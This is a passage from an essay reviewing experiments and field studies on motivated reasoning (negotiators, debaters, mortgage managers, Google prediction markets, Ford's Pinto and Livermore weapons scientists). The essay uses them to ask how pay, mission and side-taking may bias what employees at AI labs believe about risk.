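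The sellers' agents privately valued it at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. That gap is about 1.2 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen seller's agent would have a higher figure than a randomly chosen buyer's agent about four times in five. The agents probably believed their valuations, because only the experimenter would see them and the agents lost money by being wrong.

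The agents also knew that their role had biased their private valuations, and rated the bias at 4.6 on average on a scale from 0 to 10. But they greatly underestimated its size. The buyers' agents thought that their role had lowered their figure by $130,000, when their average was $4.2 million below the experts'. The agents could also bet on their own accuracy, and those who bet were no more accurate than those who didn't. So an employee who says "of course I'm biased, but I've allowed for it" may still have allowed for too little.

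### Does the money matter?

Moore and colleagues also varied how they paid the agents. Some received a fixed fee, some a share of their client's gains, and some a payment that the client could set afterwards, to mimic a firm hoping for repeat business. The table shows what the agents told their clients.

| Agent's pay | Agents who endorsed the client's valuation outright | Suggested revisions that went further in the client's favor |
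|---|---|---|
| $9 fixed fee | 50% | 56% |
| $3 plus a share of the client's result | 52% | 70% |
| $3 plus up to $10 at the client's discretion | 17% | 67% |

Agents hoping for a reward from the client were much less likely to just endorse the client's figure, and when they suggested a change, they usually told sellers to ask for more or buyers to offer less. But the pay scheme did not significantly affect the agents' private valuations. Agents on a fixed fee still came to believe in their client's side, even though they gained nothing from the client's success.

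This is only weak evidence against equity as a cause of convenient beliefs. With 56 agents divided among two sides and three pay schemes, each combination had about nine people, so even a sizable effect of pay could have gone unnoticed. The sums were also tiny. An agent would have earned $2.50 for moving the sale price by $5 million, more than a third of what the experts thought the company was worth.

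Moore and colleagues suggest another explanation, though the experiment did not test it directly. People who take a side when money is involved can tell themselves they only did it for the money, and keep their beliefs unchanged. People without that excuse have to find another reason for what they said, and the easiest one is that it was true. If so, an engineer who openly admits to being there for the shares might see the risks more clearly than a colleague on the same pay who says that money has nothing to do with it.

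Some evidence from outside laboratory experiments suggests that ownership changes beliefs. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, cite a 2007 study of squatters, some of whom received legal title to their land through a process close to a lottery. The new owners became more favorable to free markets. This looks like motivated reasoning, but people who have just benefited from property rights may also have learned something true about them.

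After finding little effect of pay, Moore and colleagues tested personal ties. Another 112 people acted out the same sale, with every agent receiving a fixed $9. Some agents never met their clients, some only passed papers to them, and some first spent a few minutes chatting with them about their home towns and hobbies. The sellers' agents again gave higher private valuations than the buyers' agents, $16.5 million against $11.3 million. The chat made no significant difference. Agents who never met their clients leaned towards their client's side by $1.4 million on average, and the others by $3.5 million, but with so few people a difference of that size could easily be chance. A few minutes of small talk also creates a much weaker tie than years of friendship at work.

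### Debaters who persuade themselves

Most people in these experiments were amateurs in an unfamiliar role. Schwardmann and colleagues instead studied experienced debaters at four international competitions, two held in person in 2019 and two online in 2020 and 2021. The organizers of such competitions randomly assign debaters to a side and give them 15 minutes to prepare, with no research allowed. The researchers surveyed the debaters just before and right after each debate. In all, 473 debaters from 58 countries filled in 4,854 surveys on 19 motions.

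Debaters estimated the chance that a factual claim related to their motion was true. For a motion regretting the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement, the claim was that more than 35 percent of UK citizens in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen Area. Debaters also estimated the chance that their side of the motion would win most of the other debates held at the same time, so their opinion of their own talent did not affect the estimate. They then divided some money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

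After 15 minutes on their assigned side, debaters gave more credence to factual claims that helped that side and were more confident in its case. Each effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation. If you picked one debater at random from each side, the one whose side a claim helped would give it more credence about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the assignment had no effect. There was only weak evidence that debaters' charity decisions also favored their assigned side.

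After an hour of hearing the other side, the debaters could list more opposing arguments than before the debate, but their beliefs were still about as far apart. More experienced and more successful debaters were less likely to change their factual beliefs, but just as likely to become overconfident in their side. Expert judges at the competitions predicted the effect.

Larger rewards for accuracy did not clearly help either, but the rewards deserve a closer look. Debaters won a cash prize with probability

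w = 1 − (R − r/100)²

where r is the percentage they reported and R is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Under this rule, honest reporting gives the best chance of winning. Suppose the evidence supports 60 percent and a debater reports exactly that. Her chance of the prize is 76 percent. If she has talked herself into 80 percent, it is 72 percent. Her self-persuasion costs her four percentage points, which is worth 20 cents when the prize is €5 and €2 when it is €50. The real cost was lower still, because the researchers paid out on only some of the reports. So the tenfold increase in incentives that Schwardmann and colleagues describe is genuine, but the larger reward still gave a debater very little reason to correct a moderate bias. In confidence about the motion, the larger prize did seem to reduce self-persuasion somewhat, though not by a statistically significant amount.

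Debaters also thought up more arguments for their own side and failed to account for this, which explains part of the shift. Judges gave higher marks to debaters who happened to believe in their assigned side. An organization that promotes its most persuasive people may therefore promote sincere believers without trying to, including some who came to believe by having to make its case.

Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that the effect among debaters was about 21 percent of the average effect in comparable laboratory studies. They suggest that the laboratory studies may have used unusually divisive issues, or that journals may have preferred to publish large effects. For experienced people doing familiar work, a small shift is a better guess than a large one, given this result, the smaller effect in the replication of the lawsuit experiment, and the modest effect among auditors. These effects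 are also differences between people on opposite sides. Someone who has taken a side would presumably differ less from someone who has taken none, perhaps half as much.

### A good cause as a reason to believe

People usually say that beliefs should follow the evidence. In *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, Cusimano and Lombrozo cite a survey in which 78 percent of participants agreed it was important to them to be able to justify their beliefs with rational arguments and evidence. Their own experiments suggest that many people make exceptions when a belief seems morally good.

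In the first of three studies, 839 American adults each read one of six stories. In one, campus police find cocaine in the room of Adam's old friend John, who has no roommate and has been seen with drug dealers. John says the drugs are not his and asks Adam to trust him. Participants estimated the probability that a perfectly impartial computer with all of Adam's information would assign to John's innocence, then said what Adam ought to believe. In other stories, a newlywed learns that 70 percent of marriages like his end in divorce, and a woman learns that her husband has a cancer that only 15 percent of patients survive for more than a year.

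Across the three studies, participants recommended beliefs more hopeful than an impartial observer's, so they did not think that only evidence should count. Cusimano and Lombrozo found that people do this in two ways. They may require less evidence of a loyal friend than of a stranger, so that the same evidence is enough for the friend but not for the stranger. In some circumstances, they may also admit that the evidence is insufficient but say that the friend should believe anyway.

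The later studies compared two people who had pooled all their evidence and reached the same hopeful conclusion. Participants judged the belief more justified if the believer had a moral reason for hope than if the believer merely preferred it to be true. This could matter at a lab that presents its work as a mission. An employee who wants her shares to do well would probably be embarrassed to believe in the company for that reason. But if she sees the company as serving humanity, giving it the benefit of the doubt may feel like loyalty, and her colleagues may admire her for it.

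But a mission could also make people stricter. Cusimano and Lombrozo found that people demand more evidence for a belief that is morally risky. Adam's trust in John does little harm if John turns out to be guilty, but "this model is safe to release" is risky to believe if a mistake could hurt millions. An employee who thinks of the mission mainly as preventing a disaster might therefore ask for more proof than someone who regards the product as ordinary software. The experiments tested what people recommend to characters in stories, and they do not settle which tendency would be stronger in a company.

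A mission may also make people behave worse without changing what they believe. John List and Fatemeh Momeni tested this in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, a field experiment in which they hired people for a short job and told some of them about the employer's charitable giving. Those workers were more likely to cheat on the job. List and Momeni attribute this to moral licensing, in which a good deed makes people feel entitled to a bad one, much like the ledger metaphor in Ashforth and Anand's list of rationalizations. However, the workers cheated their employer rather than the public, and the charity was unrelated to their task, whereas staff at an AI lab may see the work itself as the good deed.

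### When someone else would do it anyway

The replacement excuse depends on how much difference one person's refusal would make. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech offered people money to agree to the killing of laboratory mice. Some participants decided alone about a single mouse. Others decided simultaneously in groups, and all of a group's mice died if even one member agreed. People in groups were more willing to agree, and their beliefs about whether their own choice would matter explained much of the difference.

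A hypothetical example shows how strong this pressure can be even in a fairly principled group. Ten people decide at once, and each expects each of the others to refuse with probability 70 percent. One person's refusal saves the mice only if the other nine also refuse, which happens with probability 0.7⁹, or about 4 percent. Someone who cares only about the outcome and would want $100 to cause the deaths on her own should then agree for about $4. If she expected each of the others to refuse with probability 90 percent, her refusal would save the mice about 39 percent of the time, and she would want about $39.

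She is not fooling herself if her guess about the others is honest. But that guess could easily be biased, because the worse she thinks of her colleagues, the less her own choice seems to matter. The excuse is also stronger in this example than it would be in most jobs, because the mice die whoever agrees, whereas replacing an unwilling engineer has the drawbacks that the LessWrong post mentioned.

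In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2023), Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir studied when people stop relying on the replacement excuse. Participants could act selfishly at other people's expense, and in some versions another participant could do so if they declined. People behaved more selfishly when someone else could step in, but only if no social norm clearly condemned the action.

Frontier AI seems closer to the case without a norm, since well-informed people disagree about whether building it is acceptable, so we expect the replacement excuse to have some effect there. It should have less effect on someone whose friends all think working at a lab is wrong, and it could weaken generally if the profession came to agree that a particular kind of work was unacceptable. These experiments did not test how quickly one AI lab would take over work that another gave up.

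### Who takes the job, and at what price

In these experiments, the experimenter assigned people to their positions, whereas employees choose their jobs. Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber studied that choice in *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work*, using laboratory experiments, surveys and labor-market data. The people who cared least about acting morally were the most willing to accept work that others saw as immoral, and such work tended to pay more.

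The extra pay for a job that many regard as wrong reflects how reluctant the last person hired was, so it can be large even when half the staff have no objection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people are equally good at such a job. Forty don't mind it, 30 would want an extra $10,000 a year, and 30 would want an extra $50,000. An employer who needs 40 people pays no premium. If everyone gets the same salary, an employer who needs 60 pays the extra $10,000 to all of them, including the 40 who would have come without it. An employer who needs 80 pays them all an extra $50,000.

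Even that much is hard to infer from salaries at an AI lab, because the labs compete for people with scarce skills and would have to pay them well whatever the work. Some employees may also accept less than they could earn elsewhere because they admire the work.

The result is hard to apply to AI for a more basic reason. The participants were asked about work that most people agreed was immoral, so those who accepted it plausibly cared less about morality. Hiring at an AI lab may instead favor people who see less danger in the work, as in the earlier example of the 1,000 candidates. Those people may care about morality as much as anyone.

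### From an hour's role to a career

Random assignment can show that taking a side changes what people believe, but not that wanting that side to be right caused the change. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) lists this among the field's open questions, because a measured bias can come from motivated reasoning or from some other process. A debater who has spent 15 minutes collecting arguments for one side has more of them in mind, so her beliefs might shift even if she doesn't care who wins. Similarly, an engineer who spends her days on safeguards that mostly work could come to think they are reliable even if she has no wish to believe it. Regularly reviewing the failures might be enough to correct her bias, but it might not help someone who needs to believe that the safeguards work.

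Years of immersion could produce much larger effects than these experiments found. Hutmacher and colleagues think that motivated reasoning probably depends on how central a belief is to a person's identity, although they call for more research on this. The value of E-Settle was not central to any participant's identity, and a debater may argue the opposite side at her next competition. A researcher who has spent ten years on AI and married a colleague has more of her identity at stake. But she has also had ten years to see the technology go wrong, an opportunity that participants in a one-hour experiment lack.

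The results are also hard to extrapolate to larger stakes. A few dollars made no detectable difference to the agents' private valuations, but we can infer very little from that about the effect of shares worth several million. A lab could test this by giving large blocks of equity to a random half of its new recruits and comparing the two groups' beliefs a few years later, but no lab is likely to agree to it. The rewards for accuracy were just as small, so we also don't know whether a person with a great deal to lose from a mistake would overcome the bias toward her own side.

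An uncertain catastrophe is the hardest thing to reproduce in an experiment. In these studies, the judge had already made his award, the professors had already valued the company, and the debaters' factual claims were already true or false, so the researchers could measure errors and pay people for avoiding them. A lab employee who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent may wait decades without learning whether that was too low. No bonus scheme could reward her for having said 20 percent, because if the catastrophe happened, no one would be alive to receive the bonus.

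## Field studies of what employees believed

People in the experiments had little time to grow attached to a side and only small sums at stake. Other researchers have looked for signs of belief among people with real careers, by checking what employees did with their own money or by letting them bet on their company's plans. These researchers could not assign people to careers at random.

### Mortgage managers who bought houses

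Before the 2008 financial crisis, Wall Street firms pooled home loans and sold investors claims on the repayments. This practice, called securitization, contributed to a housing boom. Home prices in 20 large US metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30 percent. Afterwards, many people found it hard to believe that the staff who handled these loans had not seen the crash coming.

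Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, investigated this by using public records to trace how 400 midlevel managers in securitization, such as vice presidents and managing directors, bought and sold homes for themselves. They took the managers' names from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference, held in early 2006. They compared the managers with 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practice real estate law. The analysts worked for similar firms and, like the managers, earned more during the boom. The lawyers were about the same age as the managers and worked in the same places.

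A manager might praise mortgage securities at the office to please her boss or earn a bonus, but neither motive gives her a reason to buy a second house that she expects to lose value. If she buys a second house, she probably believes what she says about the housing market.

Managers who expected a crash should have sold homes between 2004 and 2006, or at least avoided buying more. The table shows the number of purchases and sales per 100 homeowners in each group. A purchase here means buying an additional home or moving to a more expensive one, and a sale means selling a home without replacing it.

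| Transaction | Year | Securitization managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| | 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| | 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Sales | 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| | 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| | 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

The managers were no quicker to sell their homes than the other groups, and they bought more. After adjustment for age and for already owning several homes, the difference in purchases between managers and analysts was statistically significant in 2005 but not in 2004 or 2006.

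Among other explanations, Cheng and colleagues considered whether the managers may have had more money to spend. The average income on the managers' mortgage applications rose by 37 percent from the years before the boom to the boom years, compared with 16 percent for the analysts. But a manager who expected a crash would have expected to lose her bonuses too, and would have bought a cheaper house relative to her income. On average, the managers' purchases instead went from 3.2 to 3.4 times their income, while the analysts' went from 2.9 to 3.1. The income figures are rough, because lenders often left out part of a borrower's pay. In 2007 and 2008 the managers were also much quicker than the other groups to sell homes they had bought during the boom. The extra sales came mostly from people who had lost their jobs, which suggests that they had expected their high incomes to last.

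The managers also did not borrow unusually large shares of the price of their houses, or favor states where lenders have trouble pursuing a defaulting borrower's other assets. This suggests that they were not buying with borrowed money in expectation of a crash, planning to leave the lender with the loss.

Location does not seem to explain the purchases either. Among homeowners in the New York area, the managers bought more than the analysts in 2004 and 2005. The gap was wider in Southern California, where the boom was more extreme and a well-informed person had more reason to hold back, but that comparison involved only 52 people. The managers' additional homes were more likely than the analysts' to be condominiums but were no farther away, so the managers may have bought some to rent out.

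If the managers saw the bubble and tried to sell their homes at the top, they timed it badly. Cheng and colleagues compared each person's returns with what they would have earned by keeping the homes they owned in 2000 and never trading again. By the end of 2010, trading had cost the managers 3.8 percentage points of return, and the analysts and lawyers about 2 points each. Managers at firms that issued mortgage securities lost 7.2 points, compared with 1.6 for those at firms that invested in them. This is evidence against the popular view that the sellers of mortgage securities knew a crash was coming and kept quiet about it.

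The evidence that the managers were not cautious is stronger than the evidence that they were unusually optimistic. When Cheng and colleagues compared only managers and analysts at the same 19 firms, the managers clearly bought more than the analysts in 2002–2003 and 2006–2007, but not in 2004–2005.

### What a house purchase leaves open

A home purchase shows that the buyer thought a crash was unlikely enough to risk, but she may still have thought it possible. Suppose that a house will gain 10 percent if the boom continues and lose 30 percent if it ends. Leaving aside rent, interest and the pleasure of owning the place, a buyer comes out ahead on average if the chance of a crash is below 25 percent. A manager who thought the market had a 20 percent chance of crashing could sensibly buy a house and still spend her working day expanding that market.

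Cheng and colleagues tested whether the managers thought a crisis was "likely and imminent". The purchases are good evidence that most did not, but much weaker evidence that the managers had no worries. The distinction matters at AI labs, where some staff who think a catastrophe is unlikely still put the chance at 10 percent or more.

The managers could also have sincerely believed that house prices would hold up while thinking poorly of their products. Cheng and colleagues mention emails, uncovered in lawsuits, in which people who worked on mortgage securities called them garbage. Such a person might have expected borrowers with poor credit to default but homes in her own neighborhood to keep their value. The managers probably did not have poor credit themselves, so their own housing decisions are weak evidence of what they thought of the riskiest loans.

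Property records also omit the rest of a household's finances. A few managers might have bought houses and bet against homebuilders' shares at the same time. Cheng and colleagues think offsetting the risk this way would have been difficult and costly, but they can't rule it out.

Even if the managers sincerely expected house prices to hold up, they may not have been reasoning badly. Cheng and colleagues accept that someone who rationally weighed all the available information might still have missed the bubble. In a preliminary draft, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) reported that real estate lawyers had done better than the securitization managers with their own homes. Because the lawyers knew the property market, they may have seen trouble that the managers missed, but they may also have done well for other reasons, such as being good at spotting deals. The comparison is not in the main text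 of the published article.

### Bets on the company's own plans

Economists have used prediction markets to learn what employees think of their own employer's prospects. In these markets, people trade contracts that pay out if a particular event happens. If a contract pays 1 unit when a product launches on time and nothing otherwise, a price of 0.46 means that traders as a group put the chance of an on-time launch at roughly 46 percent.

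*Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) studied markets that Google had run for its employees since April 2005. Each quarter, staff could bet an artificial currency called Goobles on 25 to 30 questions, such as whether a project would finish on time or how many people would use Gmail. Their winnings became tickets for a prize draw worth $10,000 a quarter, or about $25 to $100 per active trader. In all, 1,463 employees made at least one trade.

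The researchers could tell which outcome would be better for Google in 157 of the 270 markets. In these markets, contracts on good outcomes were overpriced by about 10 percentage points. Where there were only two possible outcomes, the better one traded at 46 percent on average and its buyers lost 26 points, which implies that it came true only about 20 percent of the time, counting each trade equally.

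Unforeseeable bad luck at Google probably doesn't explain the bias, because the company's share price more than tripled over the period, and most of the rise came in 2005, when the bias was largest.

The optimism was limited to matters that employees largely controlled, such as finishing projects, meeting quality targets and opening offices. Staff were not overoptimistic about demand for Google's products or about outside events that affected the company. They seem to have overrated their ability to deliver on plans, not everything about their employer. At an AI lab, the belief that a safeguard will be ready before the next release is also about delivering on a plan.

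Some of the optimism may have been for show. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, point out that employees could bid up a contract to make their own project look healthy, and Google displayed the prices on its intranet home page. But one anecdote suggests that staff did not always flatter their bosses. After Google had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive for a new team, a manager got a laugh at a company meeting by saying he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing" among traders, who had bet heavily against the hire.

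People who worked on a project and their friends made about 10 percent of the trades in the markets about it. They were more optimistic than other traders, but on average they broke even. If their optimism had been pure bias, they should have lost. Perhaps they also knew things that other traders did not, which roughly offset their excess optimism.

The same article covers markets at Ford and Koch Industries. In the 2013 version, Ford's markets on proposed car features, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner, were also too optimistic about what focus groups would like. The summary of the published version, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), mentions an optimism bias only at Google, so the Ford result is less certain.

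### Newcomers, veterans and the share price

New employees at Google were more optimistic than people who had been there longer. Experienced software engineers at the company's headquarters were less optimistic and more successful than other traders. These findings are evidence against the idea that employees become more convinced of a company's virtues with every year they work there.

People who choose a company partly because they believe in it would arrive optimistic, and could then grow more realistic as they watched projects slip. Cowgill and Zitzewitz raise the first half of this explanation. But the first weeks in a new job can also create enthusiasm, and Google was growing so fast that it may have hired a different kind of person in 2007 than in 2003. Selective departures are a less likely explanation, because employees with the least faith in a company would usually leave first,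 which would make veterans more optimistic than newcomers.

The bias shrank between 2005 and 2007. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that traders made better forecasts as they gained experience, but also that people who had done badly tended to trade less afterwards, so learning explains only part of the improvement. Google's employees also found out within three months whether they had been right, unlike people who estimate the chance of a rare disaster.

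Optimism also moved with Google's share price. A 2 percent rise in a day, which was fairly ordinary at the time, made the contracts on good outcomes 4.4 percentage points more overpriced the next day, after which the effect faded. The result held when Cowgill and colleagues adjusted for the day of the week and wider stock market movements.

The extra hope that came with a rise in the share price was misplaced, because people who bet on good outcomes for the company's projects lost more than usual. If the rise had reflected real good news that justified the hope, those outcomes would also have happened more often, and the bettors' losses would not have grown.

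The result fits the idea that owning shares distorted the employees' judgment, but an employee with no shares might also be cheerful after reading that her company had had a good day. A better test would compare employees with large and small holdings on the same days. If the effect were strongest among those with the largest holdings, ownership would be the likelier cause.

### Holding the employer's shares

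An employee who keeps her savings in her company's shares could lose her salary and her savings at once, as many people at Enron did. If she keeps the shares when she is free to sell them, she would seem to have great confidence in her employer.

Cheng and colleagues studied houses rather than trades in company shares. They cite a 2009 article by Lauren Cohen on loyalty and investment, and argue that loyalty may influence what employees do with their employer's stock. Heavy holdings are therefore an ambiguous measure of confidence, because an employee who thinks the price is too high might still keep her shares if selling feels like a betrayal.

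Equity can also influence who takes a job. Cowgill and Zitzewitz mention research suggesting that optimistic workers may cost a company less to employ. Suppose a company offers shares with a market value of $100,000. An applicant who thinks they are worth $150,000 might accept a salary that a more skeptical applicant would turn down. A company that pays largely in shares could therefore end up with a mostly optimistic staff even before owning shares has influenced anyone's judgment.

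### The job or the person

Researchers can use surveys to ask about a contested hazard directly, but surveys have the same trouble separating cause from effect. Lianne Lefsrud and Renate Meyer (2012), in *Science or Science Fiction?*, analyzed what 1,077 professional engineers and geoscientists in Alberta, the center of Canada's oil industry, wrote about climate change. The respondents disagreed about the science, what should be done and who counted as an expert, which is a good reason not to treat a profession as if it had one opinion.

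If oil company employees in such a survey are less worried than the other respondents, their jobs may have reassured them, or people who were already unworried may have been more willing to take those jobs. Training could also matter, since a geologist who has studied natural changes in climate over millions of years may see recent warming differently, whoever employs her. A single survey can't separate these possibilities. Researchers could learn more by questioning the same people before they enter the industry and again several years later, and by following those who leave.

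The securitization study has a similar gap. Comparing managers with analysts at similar firms helps rule out the explanation that finance as a whole attracts optimists, but people with faith in the housing market may have been drawn to mortgage securities in particular. The conference list also probably omitted anyone who had become alarmed and left the business by the end of 2005. Cheng and colleagues say that their tests cannot distinguish between possible reasons why the managers were unaware of the danger.

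The Google study comes closest to separating the effect of the job from the effect of who takes it. Employees' optimism rose and fell with the previous day's share price, and a workforce changes too little overnight for hiring and departures to explain that. The same people must have changed their minds, unless different employees traded on good days.

Employees who sat close together tended to make similar bets, even though friendship had little effect. If someone ten feet away had bet on an outcome, a trader was 12 to 20 percent more likely to be on the same side. Managers might have been seating like-minded people together, but Google's US employees moved about every 90 days, so Cowgill and colleagues could compare each trader's bets with those of her current neighbors, her neighbors three months earlier and her neighbors three months later. Her bets resembled those of her current and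 past neighbors, but hardly those of her future ones, so the agreement seems to have come after the move.

Neighbors may have been sharing accurate information, such as news that a project was running late, so the result does not show that they made each other more optimistic. Many of the questions were also peripheral to the traders' main jobs. An engineer might take a colleague's word about a launch date but be much slower to change her mind about whether she should be working there.

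## Insider accounts from other hazardous work

House purchases and betting markets can show what employees believed, but they show little about how those beliefs formed. Some people who did hazardous work, or lived among those who did, have left accounts of that process.

### A recall coordinator who drove a Pinto

In *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (2013, first published in 1992), Dennis Gioia tries to explain why he twice voted to leave a dangerous car on the road. He joined Ford in 1972 with an engineering degree and an MBA. His decision astonished his friends, because he had marched against the Vietnam War and criticized corporate conduct in class. He told them he could change business more effectively from the inside. A year later he was Ford's field recall coordinator, overseeing about 100 recall campaigns and watching for new defects.

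Ford had developed the Pinto, a small car, in about 25 months instead of the usual 43. In crash tests, a rear impact at 31 miles per hour often ruptured the fuel tank. Eight of 11 test cars had potentially catastrophic ruptures, and the other three all had extra protection for the tank. One possible fix cost $11 a car. In an internal memo, Ford estimated that fixing 12.5 million vehicles with similar tanks would cost $137 million and bring $49.5 million in benefits, including $200,000 for each of the 180 deaths it expected the fix to prevent. Ford did not make the change. Gioia had no part in that decision and at first did not know about the tests.

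Reports of Pintos that burned after slow collisions reached Gioia a few at a time. One included photographs of a car in which several people had died, and he filed it with the others. Then he saw a burned-out Pinto at a Ford depot. It revolted him so much that he asked his department to consider a recall, but everyone voted against it, including him. When the crash tests later became known inside Ford, his office compared the Pinto with competitors' small cars. The Pinto was the worst, though not by much, and Gioia and his colleagues again voted against a recall.

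He explains this with the idea of a script, a learned mental pattern that a person uses both to recognize a situation and to decide what to do about it. His script for safety defects required either frequent reports or a directly traceable cause. The Pinto reports had neither, so he set them aside without much thought. He had far too many cases to think each one through. Early in the job he woke at night wondering whether he had left a stranger at risk, but he learned to suppress such feelings. By the time the photographs arrived, staying calm was part of his routine, and they did not change that.

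A script can mislead someone who doesn't want any particular answer, so this is not motivated reasoning. Gioia remembers no strong ethical overtones to the case. Schwitzgebel and Ellis's tests for rationalization would have detected little, because Gioia had not argued himself into anything.

However, scripts explain the later vote less well, because by then the office had the crash data and discussed it. The comparison with other companies' cars decided the vote, which is close to what Ashforth and Anand call social weighting. Gioia argues that even deliberate discussion relied on learned categories. He may be right, but a theory this flexible could explain almost any decision against a recall. An oil crisis was also threatening jobs at Ford, and the Pinto was one of the few Ford models suited to the crisis. Gioia doesn't remember this influencing him, though he might not have noticed if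 it had.

He owned a Pinto the whole time and sold it to his sister. Like the mortgage managers' houses, the car suggests that he was not hiding a private fear, but it does not show that the design was acceptable. The memo's figures imply about one death for every 69,000 vehicles, a risk that many people would accept for themselves and their families. Across 12.5 million vehicles, the same risk kills 180 people. An employee can therefore reasonably feel safe using a product that her company ought to fix.

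Gioia left Ford in 1975. Ford recalled the 1971–1976 models in 1978, after the federal safety regulator had declared the car defective. Gioia later taught MBA students about his own role in the case, and for several years he still believed he had voted correctly. He then concluded that he should have done everything he could to get the cars off the road. Leaving Ford was evidently not enough to change his mind. Some students had called him a charlatan, which may have had more effect, though a business school can also shape its staff's beliefs.

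### Becoming a weapons scientist at Livermore

Hugh Gusterson was an anti-nuclear activist in San Francisco when he debated a scientist from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designed nuclear weapons. The scientist's conviction that his work was honorable impressed Gusterson. According to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*, Gusterson moved to Livermore in 1987 to study the laboratory's staff as an anthropologist. He wrote the book *Nuclear Rites* (1996) from this research.

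He had expected to find conservatives, but about three-quarters of the people he interviewed were active Christians, and some had protested against the Vietnam War. In an interview with the anti-nuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott (2012), he recalled a scientist who thought it would be immoral to work on conventional weapons but felt more comfortable with nuclear weapons because he was convinced that nobody would ever use them. The recruits' politics varied too much for them to have simply arrived with a shared ideology, although people who expected nuclear war probably applied less often.

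Yee (1998), in a review of *Nuclear Rites*, notes that Gusterson treats the security clearance investigation of new recruits as a rite of passage. In a passage reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organization, Gusterson argues that the daily secrecy that followed set the scientists apart as a privileged but somewhat isolated elite, encouraged loyalty, and could lead them to monitor themselves. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997) mentions a wife who learned what her husband was working on only by sitting in on his interview with Gusterson. A scientist who can't describe his work at home also can't find out what his family would think of it. Secrecy also made it harder to leave, because scientists could not list classified projects on a public résumé.

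The nuclear test was the more important initiation. Designers competed for a place on the test schedule and might work 80 hours a week as the date approached. According to MIT Technology Review, overcoming the technical obstacles strengthened their shared assumption that competent people can control nuclear weapons, and this confidence carried over to the military strategy behind the weapons. A successful test doesn't justify confidence in the strategy, because it shows that a bomb explodes when its designers want it to, but not what a frightened government would do with it.

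Gusterson also compared three scientists who had witnessed explosions above ground. One called the result spectacular. Another found it stunning but had a heavy feeling and continuing misgivings. The third crouched in terror and wet himself, and the experience eventually led him to stop working on such weapons. By the 1980s the tests were underground and designers watched needles flicker in a control room, so younger scientists never saw an explosion as these three had.

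Paul Brown, a weapons scientist at Livermore, gives a comparative justification for weapons research in *Ethics and Nuclear Weapons Research* (1989). He argues that nuclear weapons deter war and "buy time" for political solutions, and that abandoning the research would make the world less stable. He adds that each year without a major war between the superpowers is further evidence that deterrence works.

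The evidence is weaker than it sounds. If deterrence carried a 1 percent risk of nuclear war each year, the chance of getting through the 43 years he mentions without one would still be about 65 percent. If the annual risk were 0.1 percent, it would be about 96 percent. The peaceful record is therefore only about one and a half times as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one.

Brown also quotes the political scientist Joseph Nye, who points out that nuclear weapons would deter nobody if everyone were sure they would never be used. This conflicts with what the scientists told Gusterson, that the weapons would never be used. To rely on deterrence, they had to accept some chance of nuclear war as a risk worth taking. Some may have meant this and used "never" loosely, but believing the weapons will never be used is much easier to live with than accepting that risk.

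Some evidence suggests that deterrence was a real reason for weapons research, not just a convenient one. In the 1980s President Reagan promoted the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against nuclear missiles. American Scientist's *An Ethical Evolution* describes the historian Sarah Bridger's argument that scientists objected to the plan because it undermined deterrence. People who only wanted an excuse for their work would have had less reason to object. At Livermore, opinions of the shield varied widely. Brown reports that the laboratory's analyses were often less optimistic than those of the shield's supporters, and that Roy Woodruff, who had run the weapon design program, resigned in a dispute over inflated claims about a laser weapon.

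But Livermore's conduct also served its own interests. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* describes nuclear tests as the laboratory's main product, which gave it a strong reason to argue for more of them. Gusterson told Caldicott that after US testing stopped in 1992, the weapons laboratories bargained for more money to simulate tests than they had received for conducting them. The laboratories may still have been right that aging weapons needed checking.

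Brown writes that passing demonstrators at the gates made him think more thoroughly about the ethics of his job, and that this strengthened his convictions about it. Similarly, the debaters in Schwardmann and colleagues' study kept most of their bias after an hour of hearing the other side.

Donald King, an administrator who quit and joined the antinuclear movement, believed that most employees had simply needed a well-paid job and had rarely considered its morality, according to another passage by Gusterson that the Los Alamos Study Group reproduces. In *At Peace With The Bomb*, a member of the nuclear weapons establishment says that most staff thought deterrence was enough to justify their careers. Both could be true, because someone who already has an answer that all her colleagues accept has little reason to think further.

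### After the German bomb

The physicist Joseph Rotblat worked on the first atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one. In *leaving manhatten project*, Miller (2005) quotes a passage showing that Rotblat "gradually" worked out the rationale that the Allies needed the bomb only to threaten retaliation if Germany used one. He never imagined that the Allies would use it.

Rotblat's essay *Leaving the bomb project* (1985) describes how he gave up that rationale. In *Rotblat Account*, a long extract from the essay, he recalls a dinner at Los Alamos in March 1944. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, remarked that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. Rotblat was shocked but stayed for another nine months. *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him as saying later that he had already doubted whether his presence was justified, but could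 not be sure that the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut.

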